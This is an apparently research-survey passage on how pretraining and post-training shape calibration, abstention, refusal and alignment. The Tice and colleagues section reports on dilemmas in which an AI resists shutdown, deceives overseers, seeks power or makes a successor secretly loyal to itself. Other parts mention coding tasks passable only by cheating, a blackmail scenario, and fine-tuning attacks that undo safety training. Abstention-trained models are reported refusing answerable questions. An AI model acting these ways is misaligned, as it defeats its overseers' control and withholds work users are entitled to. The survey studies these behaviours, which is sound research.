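Xie and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies of it, each with a different method, on the same material from seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

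| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one tenth of the model's answers to trivia questions had an average confidence of 100% but were right only 45% of the time. After SFT, the corresponding tenth had an average confidence of 46% and were right 44% of the time.

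For maths and trivia, the SFT data consisted of correct answers that the model had generated. This protected its accuracy. SFT on the solutions supplied with GSM8K cut its score from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. But the data also included the datasets' own labels for the classification tasks, and examples in which the model judged its right and wrong answers. The lower error on maths and trivia may be due more to these self-assessment examples than to the correct answers. The test questions came from the same seven tasks, so the gain may not extend to others.

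The copy trained with reinforcement learning was trained on the same material, but it was rewarded for choosing the right verdict, "Yes" or "No". If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" every time. This probably explains why the copy's probabilities stayed so extreme. Its calibration error and the DPO copy's both fell slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to better accuracy. Because all three copies started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how much the method would harm a base model's calibration.

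### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also target stated confidence directly. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (c − y)²

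The penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 70%, but only 0.40 for 100%.

If RLCR used log loss instead of the Brier score as its penalty, a model could sometimes get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19 even with honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would get 0. With the Brier score, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p² when the confidence is honest, so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward.

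Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, an off-the-shelf reasoning model, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. On maths, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14, while training with a reward for correctness alone reduced it only to 0.32. On general reasoning questions outside the training data, RLCR reduced the error from 0.47 to 0.31.

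The remaining error seems to arise partly because the model almost always stated high confidence before RLCR, with fewer than 5% of its responses below 50%. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it, the same rule as in Geodesic's toy model. So a model that almost never says "30%" gets little chance to learn when 30% is right.

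They therefore added a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question 50 times, and each response got a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's own result, 1 or 0. If the model solved a question 40% of the time, a correct response got 70% and a wrong one 20%. They trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value, and the model learned to state low confidence on its wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning in them. With this SFT first, RLCR had an error of 0.09 on maths and 0.18 on the other questions, and four related methods also improved.

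The same obstacle may explain why reinforcement learning failed to calibrate Qwen3-14B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). Over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. SFT from the same starting model reduced the error to 0.031. The researchers had barely tuned their reinforcement learning runs, but the result matches what theory predicts for a behaviour as rare as stating low confidence.

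Newer methods vary this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead sets a confidence target and scores the choice between answering and abstaining. With a target of 70%, a right answer scores 0.3, a wrong one −0.7 and abstaining 0. Averaged over all possible targets, this score is exactly half the RLCR reward. These results can't be compared directly with Xie and colleagues' 0.034, which comes from token probabilities on familiar tasks, not from stated confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes leaving the assistant's weights unchanged and using its base model to correct its confidence.

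### Which kinds of confidence fit the prior

Pretraining largely supports calibration, a desired property, and post-training can damage it, but this pattern holds only for some kinds of confidence. It holds best for the probabilities of short answers and for how often a model repeats an answer across samples, as long as the model answers directly. It holds less reliably for P(True), on which the base models' errors in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test ranged from 0.02 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B.

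Stated confidence, however, is inaccurate in base models, and improving it takes training aimed at it. As with refusing, much of the difficulty is in learning when to state low confidence, and reasoning models also rarely state it at all.

Log loss directly rewards calibrated token probabilities, so they fit the pretraining prior about as well as any desired behaviour could. Yet preference training and reinforcement learning readily distort them. This is a counterexample to the simple hypothesis that behaviours that fit the prior should be the last to regress. Pretraining can make a behaviour likely without protecting it from later training that rewards something else.

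## Admitting ignorance, before and after post-training

Abstention means declining to answer, either because the model doesn't know or because nobody could answer the question as asked. Pretraining gives a base model fairly good estimates of how likely its answers are to be right, but doesn't teach it to say "I don't know" when the estimate is low. Post-training that rewards only correct answers then tends to make the model abstain less. Developers can easily train a model to decline more often, but it is much harder to train it to decline the right questions.

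### Why text is a poor guide

When people write "I don't know", they are describing their own ignorance, not the model's. They also probably write it much less often than they read questions they can't answer, because they usually write nothing in those cases.

Worked maths solutions probably contain almost no admissions of ignorance. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM assistant, answer "I don't know" to hard maths problems. It did so 0.03% of the time and got 54% of the problems wrong. On medical questions that listed "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose that option 6.6% of the time. Granite has been through post-training, so these rates don't measure how often a base model would admit ignorance, but they show how much the rate depends on context.

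### Errors that pretraining can't avoid

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model should be expected to make things up even if its training text contains no errors. They compare writing a statement with judging one. Take a half-and-half mix of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as "judged true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

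error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that cutoff. For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. If the text always states a date but never gave this person's, the model can't tell the right date from the others. It misjudges about half of the mix, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100%.

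For facts that follow no pattern, a language model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about 20% of the birthdays stated in further text would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text states birthdays as often as the text does, and gets nearly all of the new ones wrong.

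Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all passages about birthdays say "I don't know". The writers' ignorance is unrelated to which dates the model has seen, so a model that matches the text's frequencies would say "I don't know" half the time about both familiar and unfamiliar people. It would still invent dates for unfamiliar people the other half of the time.

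The proof applies only to models that stay close to the text they learned from. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly, so δ is large. Post-training can move a model in that direction.

This result is compatible with the good calibration of base models. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability has estimated its ignorance correctly, but sampling still produces a single date, and that date is all the user sees. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers shows that the model was guessing, which a user could not tell from any one of them.

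### Why models keep guessing

According to the same account, these errors persist after post-training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of L points, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

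Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, and so favour models that guess. It is hard to measure how strongly this selection affects behaviour. But when the reward in RLVR depends only on correctness, training applies the same scoring directly, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

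In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They then tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. These percentages follow from the scores they report:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with remedy | Wrong with remedy |
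|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. So GPT-5's outputs contained a good deal of information about which answers to withhold, but it wasn't using that information when it answered only once. The remedy also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it.

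The models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty for errors. But without the remedy, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### What each stage of post-training does

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or call for a personal judgement. Others leave out a necessary detail or do not make the user's intention clear. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, but the prompt omits the dog's weight.

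The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could get perfect recall by abstaining on every question, but most of the models rarely abstained on answerable ones. Another model judged the responses, matching human labels 88% of the time.

Larger models weren't better at this, and recall was nearly the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. To separate the effects of each stage of post-training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the checkpoints of Tülu 3. SFT and then DPO raised recall on most kinds of question, but recall on questions with missing details fell sharply during SFT, possibly because the SFT data contained few of them. RLVR, the final stage, lowered recall.

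Training for reasoning had a larger effect. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the instruct models they were built from. They got worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions, the subjects their training had targeted, and often invented information that the questions left out. Both learned to reason through SFT on another model's solutions, so abstention can decline even when a model's own training doesn't reward guessing. Imitating solutions that nearly always end in an answer may be enough to cause the decline.

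The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway, so they had sometimes noticed the problem. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

### Newer models and newer facts

A question can also have an answer that a particular model doesn't know. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *DECLINECRAFT* with 300 questions about Minecraft features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, and 700 about older features. They tested 27 models, first without documents and then with five passages retrieved from the older version of the wiki. Thirteen of the models could run with or without a reasoning phase, which gave 40 configurations in total.

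On average, these configurations admitted not knowing 17% of the new facts without documents and 56% with them. The rate rose from 4% to 71% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 2% to 36% for Qwen3.5 27B. It seems much easier for a model to detect that a fact is missing from a document it has been given than from its own weights. With documents, neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting ignorance.

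Without documents, turning on reasoning lowered the abstention rate by an average of 14 points across the thirteen models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 45% to 7%. The reasoning models often denied that a new item existed, which Thakur and colleagues count as a failure because the models had no basis for the denial. Counting denials as abstentions would change the measured effect of reasoning. The prompt didn't warn the models that the game might have changed.

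### Training on examples of "I don't know"

R-Tuning, from 2024, is the best-known early method. Developers ask a model many questions, keep its correct answers, replace the wrong ones with "I don't know", and use the results for supervised fine-tuning. But a model can be right by luck or wrong because of a formatting slip, so some labels don't reflect what it knows. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoDe, which trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model will answer correctly, then uses only the quarter of examples on which the classifier is most certain.

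An and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on three other question sets. The score below measures how well a trained model answers the questions the original model knew and declines the ones it didn't. A perfect score is 100.

| Question set | Llama 3 8B: prompt only | R-Tuning | GeoDe | Qwen3 8B: prompt only | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
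| TriviaQA (used in training) | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

R-Tuning helped a lot on TriviaQA, but on the other datasets it was usually little better than asking the model to abstain when unsure. Llama's gain on SciQ was large because the prompt alone produced very few correct abstentions there. GeoDe transferred somewhat better, especially for Llama, so cleaner labels help, but most of the benefit was still on questions similar to the training data.

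### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Jha and colleagues trained two models on four-option medical questions, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable r for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so abstaining earns more on average whenever p is below (1 + r)/2.

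| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays below | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on 47% of these questions. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would give every answer a 47% chance of being right, so it would switch from always answering to always abstaining as the threshold passed 47%. Granite came close to this, but it had some ability to tell them apart, since with a reward of 0 it was right on about 70% of the few questions it still answered. Qwen changed more gradually, which suggests that it was better at telling which questions it would get right. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

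On the maths problems, where Granite almost never said "I don't know", the reward left abstention at 0%. Here the prior was an obstacle, because reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues got around this by first adding a round of SFT in which a random 30% of answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of problems, solved 35% and got 26% wrong. The version without SFT solved 66% and got 34% wrong. Unless the SFT also made the model worse at maths, abstention replaced far more right answers than wrong ones.

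*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) had better results with unanswerable questions. The starting model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, said "I don't know" to 9% of unanswerable questions and 19% of answerable ones, the reverse of the desired pattern. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the rates were 68% and 20%, so the model had learned something about when to abstain. Reinforcement learning alone raised the rate on unanswerable questions to 65%, which fits the theory, since the starting model already said "I don't know" often enough to earn rewards. Five examples in the prompt, with no training, raised it to 59%.

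However, Liang and colleagues' reward depends on whether the question has an answer, not on whether the model knows it. On an answerable question, the model loses a point for saying "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer. A model trained this way should learn to notice when a maths problem is missing a detail, but also to guess a birthday it never saw in training.

### The phrase and the occasion

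Changing how often a model abstains takes little data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of the examples in an SFT dataset and rewrote only the responses. Rewriting them as abstentions raised recall on unanswerable questions (the share on which a model abstains) in four open models, and rewriting them to encourage answering lowered it. But recall alone can't show whether a model has learned when to abstain.

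Models trained to abstain have had mixed results on new material. Liang and colleagues' model improved by 59 points on a test built from the same datasets as its SFT examples, but by only 10 and 9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Thakur and colleagues ran their Minecraft test on that model and on two models from Trust-Align, another method for training abstention. Trust-Align raised the rate of correct abstention in a 3-billion-parameter model from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Retrieval had missed the relevant passage for 9% of those questions, so missing documents can't explain most of the refusals. In all three models, part of the increase in abstention came from declining questions that other models answered correctly. None clearly improved on the best trade-offs between abstaining and answering that ordinary models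 had already reached.

A model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison of two methods has to hold the number of answered questions fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They tested TruthRL, which trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong. Zhang and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question from the original models, without further training, and withheld answers to the same number of questions, choosing those where the answers varied most in meaning. The original models had got 84.6% of these questions wrong. When the researchers chose questions using only the probability of a single answer, the figure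 was 59.5%.

TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy, then used a separate classifier of the models' internal activity to choose which answers to withhold. The error rate was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less useful, but a newly fitted classifier could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

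### Prior, reward or access

Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to say "I don't know" if the model rarely says it to begin with, but a few examples in SFT or in the prompt largely remove this obstacle. The low starting rate is only part of the problem, because most models trained to use the phrase use it too often or fail to carry it over to new subjects.

When a question has missing details or a false premise, the main obstacle to admitting ignorance is probably what post-training rewards and demonstrates. The prompt contains evidence of the problem, and reasoning models often detect it but answer anyway. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data helps, at least on similar questions.

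For facts that a model never learned, changing the reward mostly changes how cautious it is. The harder problem is that models make poor use of the information they contain about which of their answers are likely to be wrong when they write a single response. Researchers can recover much of this information by comparing several answers or reading internal activity. Using it better wouldn't remove every error, since GPT-5 still got 14% of questions wrong after checking its answers against each other.

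## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Researchers can isolate the effect of the prior by pretraining several models themselves, changing only part of the text between them, and giving every model the same post-training. Any difference between the finished models too large to be chance must come from the pretraining data. Comparisons between existing models can't separate the prior from everything else a developer did. Mistral's base model refuses less than Qwen's, for example, but the two companies also post-train their models differently.

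Experiments that change the pretraining data are expensive, so the models are usually small and researchers often train only one of each kind. The experiments show that changing what a model learns in pretraining can change the finished assistant, though some of the changes were in an unexpected direction.

### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the first controlled experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: offensive text, personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They rated each sentence or line of the training text with an automatic scorer and compared five ways of using the ratings.

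Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, so the model still learns from the bad text but also learns which marker comes before it. When the researchers later started the model's output with the "good" marker, undesirable text became up to ten times rarer. The method leaves the bad text in the data but creates a context in which such text is unlikely, and developers can then use the model only in that context.

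Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way and added the markers only in fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning on 1.6 billion tokens, about half as much text as in pretraining, these models produced more offensive text than models that had the markers from the start. On all three tasks, using the markers throughout pretraining worked at least as well as adding them later. This supports the idea that a behaviour is harder to train once a model has learned the opposite. But a program can detect all three kinds of output from the text alone, whereas refusing or admitting ignorance is right only in some situations.

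### Changing how the data depicts AI

Tice and colleagues studied how pretraining leads a model to expect an AI to act when it could resist shutdown, deceive its overseers or gain power. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first, the default model, was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced the documents that mention AI, about 9% of the total, with other documents. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a dilemma and makes a misaligned choice (third model) or an aligned one (fourth model). These documents, which included news articles, research papers and film plots, explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

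The test had 4,174 two-option dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether the effects carried over to new scenarios. They then put all four models through the same SFT and DPO, closely following Olmo 3's recipe. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice. In the tests after post-training, a system prompt told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

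| Pretraining data | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI documents filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding aligned examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and it worked just as well on the held-out questions. The model therefore hadn't just memorised answers, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The filter removed neutral articles about machine learning as well as stories about murderous robots, so we can't tell whether removing the stories caused the fall from 45% to 31%.

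The prior also largely persisted after post-training. The default model's odds of a misaligned choice were eight times those of the model with aligned examples before post-training, and still about five times as high afterwards. One reason may be that the post-training barely covered these dilemmas. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic text and dangerous requests from users, and Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the slight rise in misaligned choices they sometimes saw after post-training. Post-training aimed at shutdown and deception might have reduced the difference more.

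A model can also get a low score without special documents. OLMo 2 7B, an existing open model that Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, made the misaligned choice 8% of the time with the same system prompt. Its pretraining and post-training were both different, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

### Adding the documents late

This method would be much more practical if developers could apply it to an already pretrained model. Tice and colleagues therefore trained another model with aligned examples only in midtraining, the last 9% of training. This took about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion. After post-training, the model made the misaligned choice 14% of the time, so midtraining alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit. Without a system prompt, however, the rate was 24%, compared with 35% for the default model and 13% for the model given aligned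 examples throughout. By that measure, midtraining alone gave only half the benefit.

Adding the same documents even later, in a short extra stage after midtraining, worked almost as well as adding them throughout, giving 9% with the system prompt and 15% without it.

In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. Training on these had much less effect than training on documents about specific high-stakes dilemmas. Too much of the novels' text may have been plot and scenery, or a model of this size may not be able to apply lessons from a novel to a question about shutdown.

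### Misaligned examples and a better final model

The result for the model trained with misaligned examples is the hardest to explain. That model was the worst of the four before post-training, so the simple hypothesis predicts it would also be the worst afterwards. Instead, it made the misaligned choice 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the default model. The same post-training cut its odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about four, but cut the default model's by a factor of only 1.6.

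Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. But they also trained two models with misaligned examples added only late, in midtraining or just after it. Before post-training, these models made the misaligned choice 67% and 74% of the time. After it, both rates were still above 42%, clearly worse than the default. If exposure to bad behaviour helps, the benefit must depend on how early or how large the exposure is.

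The odd behaviour also began before post-training. The first model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up. They pretrained each model only once, so nobody knows whether a second run would give the same result.

The multiple-choice format is another limitation. The questions do distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour, since GPT-5.2 made the misaligned choice less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to act like a misaligned AI. But a model's answers don't show what it would do during a long task with real tools, and models with 6.9 billion parameters can't carry out such tasks. A further limitation is that the post-training included no reinforcement learning.

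### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, addresses several of these limitations. The researchers used three copies of a base model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same number of misaligned ones, while the third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

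On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. This order disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In ordinary chats, the two copies scored about the same on five of seven tests, including one that measures deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT. The copy with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores.

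In the chat tests, both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the third, which had no extra training. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more efficiently. This could also help explain why Tice and colleagues' model with misaligned examples ended up better than the default. But the third copy wasn't trained on the same number of unrelated documents, so the experiment can't show that the subject of the documents was what helped.

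Other experiments also found that midtraining documents can affect what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave. Identical fine-tuning then led the models to different values. This influence can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a model made its midtrained choice 90% of the time, but only 13% of the time when they changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour a competing motive.

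### Putting refusals into pretraining

The main controlled experiments on refusal come from the *Safety Pretraining* group, whose safety-focused data made a base model give far fewer harmful answers. The group pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on ordinary or safety-focused data, then gave them all post-training that included refusals. Afterwards, all the models gave almost no harmful answers, so testing them at this point would have shown no benefit from the safety-focused data.

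The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the harmless maths problems in GSM8K. This table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers:

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
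| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the facts but explained the dangers. For example, an image caption about a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. For the refusals, the researchers generated dialogues from the most harmful pages, and for the moral lessons, they turned these dialogues into educational articles.

These results support part of the simple hypothesis. Among models that looked equally safe after post-training, those whose pretraining had made refusal more likely regressed least. However, the experiment can't show whether this was due to the higher prior or to the variety of the refusals. The added data contained refusals in many different settings, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that varied refusals are more stable whatever the prior was.

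Training on only safe text made the models slightly worse. A model that has seen little harmful text may be less able to recognise a harmful request, though it has still seen plenty of examples of people answering questions.

The researchers reduced the rate to about 8% by also scattering a warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining. During generation, the system drops possible continuations when the model predicts that the tag is likely to come next. Like Korbak and colleagues' markers, the tag lets the model learn from bad text while keeping it separate from other text. Introducing the tag only in post-training left the rate at about 30%.

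### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues from the same group varied the timing. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and using only safe text until then.

With ordinary text generation, the base models that started getting the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, and the one that never got it gave the most. The pattern was similar after post-training. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% gave the best protection. But with the tags and the special way of generating text, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

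Introducing the safety data early didn't make the models refuse too much. With ordinary generation, models that got the data from the beginning or after 20% of pretraining were slightly more willing than the others to answer harmless requests. With the special method, models that got the data early refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

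Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety data more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. The experiment doesn't fully isolate timing, because models given safety data earlier also get more of it in total. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the models with the most safety data weren't always the safest. The researchers seem to have pretrained each model only once, so small differences between starting points could be due to chance.

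### Safety verdicts inside the text

*Beyond Safe Data*, from June 2026, describes a different change to the pretraining text. After every hundred words or so, the researchers inserted a short verdict from an automatic classifier that marked the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. They call these verdicts safety reflections. The aim was to get the model to check its own output as it writes, and to stop after an unsafe passage. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested every combination of verdicts in pretraining and post-training. These are the rates of harmful answers under the most effective of three attacks:

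| | No verdicts in post-training | Verdicts in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No verdicts in pretraining | 64% | 18% |
| Verdicts in pretraining | 65% | 7% |

Verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training included them too. Under another attack, including them only in pretraining raised the share of harmful answers from 36% to 60%. The model may have learned to write verdicts in web text and then learned from ordinary post-training that chat responses don't contain them. When post-training included verdicts, adding them to pretraining too cut the odds of a harmful answer by a further factor of 2.7.

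The method didn't seem to increase over-refusal. On 300 everyday requests, the model with verdicts scored 96.0% for helpfulness and the ordinary model 93.7%, a difference of only seven requests. SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, scored 88.7%, but it had different post-training.

The protection depended on the developer controlling any later fine-tuning. The researchers mixed a few of the original training examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin each response with a verdict. These measures reduced the rate of harmful answers from 21% to 0% after fine-tuning on maths, and from 80% to 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

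The same paper shows that filtering alone can fail, because a model can be capable of a behaviour that is absent from its training text. The researchers trained a small model on facts about invented drugs. They removed all text that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it, but kept text about each drug's side effects. Under attack, the model still named a suitable drug for 31% of harmful requests, because it could reverse the facts it had learned. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly stopped this, but reduced the model's accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

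### Honesty, disagreement and calibration

These experiments measure toxicity, refusal and choices in dilemmas about AI, so they provide little evidence about the other main behaviours. Some of Tice and colleagues' questions concern sycophancy and deception, but their main results combine all the topics. Picking the honest option in a story about an AI is also very different from telling a user that their sum is wrong. In OpenAI's test of deception in chats, which is closer to everyday honesty, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI.

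None of the experiments varied how often assistants in the pretraining data correct their users. Researchers could pretrain two models, one with added dialogues in which an assistant keeps a right answer under pressure, and the other with added dialogues in which the assistant gives way. They could then give both models the same post-training and measure how far each moves towards a user's wrong answer. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 began giving way soon after instruction data entered its training, which suggests that such dialogues could have a large effect.

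Calibration and admitting ignorance are harder to teach this way, because the writer of a training document can't know which facts a future model will have learned. Documents about a modest AI might make the model express doubt more often without making those expressions more accurate. Developers could address this by pausing pretraining, testing what the model knows, and writing documents for midtraining that match the results.

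## Experiments that train a model toward or against its initial leaning

If a model's existing preferences make training harder, training it against a preference should take more work than strengthening that preference. Researchers can test this without new pretraining by keeping the model, questions and training method the same and reversing only which answers count as correct. In such experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) overturned existing preferences almost immediately. Reinforcement learning depended more on the model's initial behaviour, and failed when the model almost never produced the desired behaviour.

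### Six values, each trained both ways

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions have two reasonable answers each and cover six cultural values, such as individual choice versus loyalty to a group. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects left out of the training.

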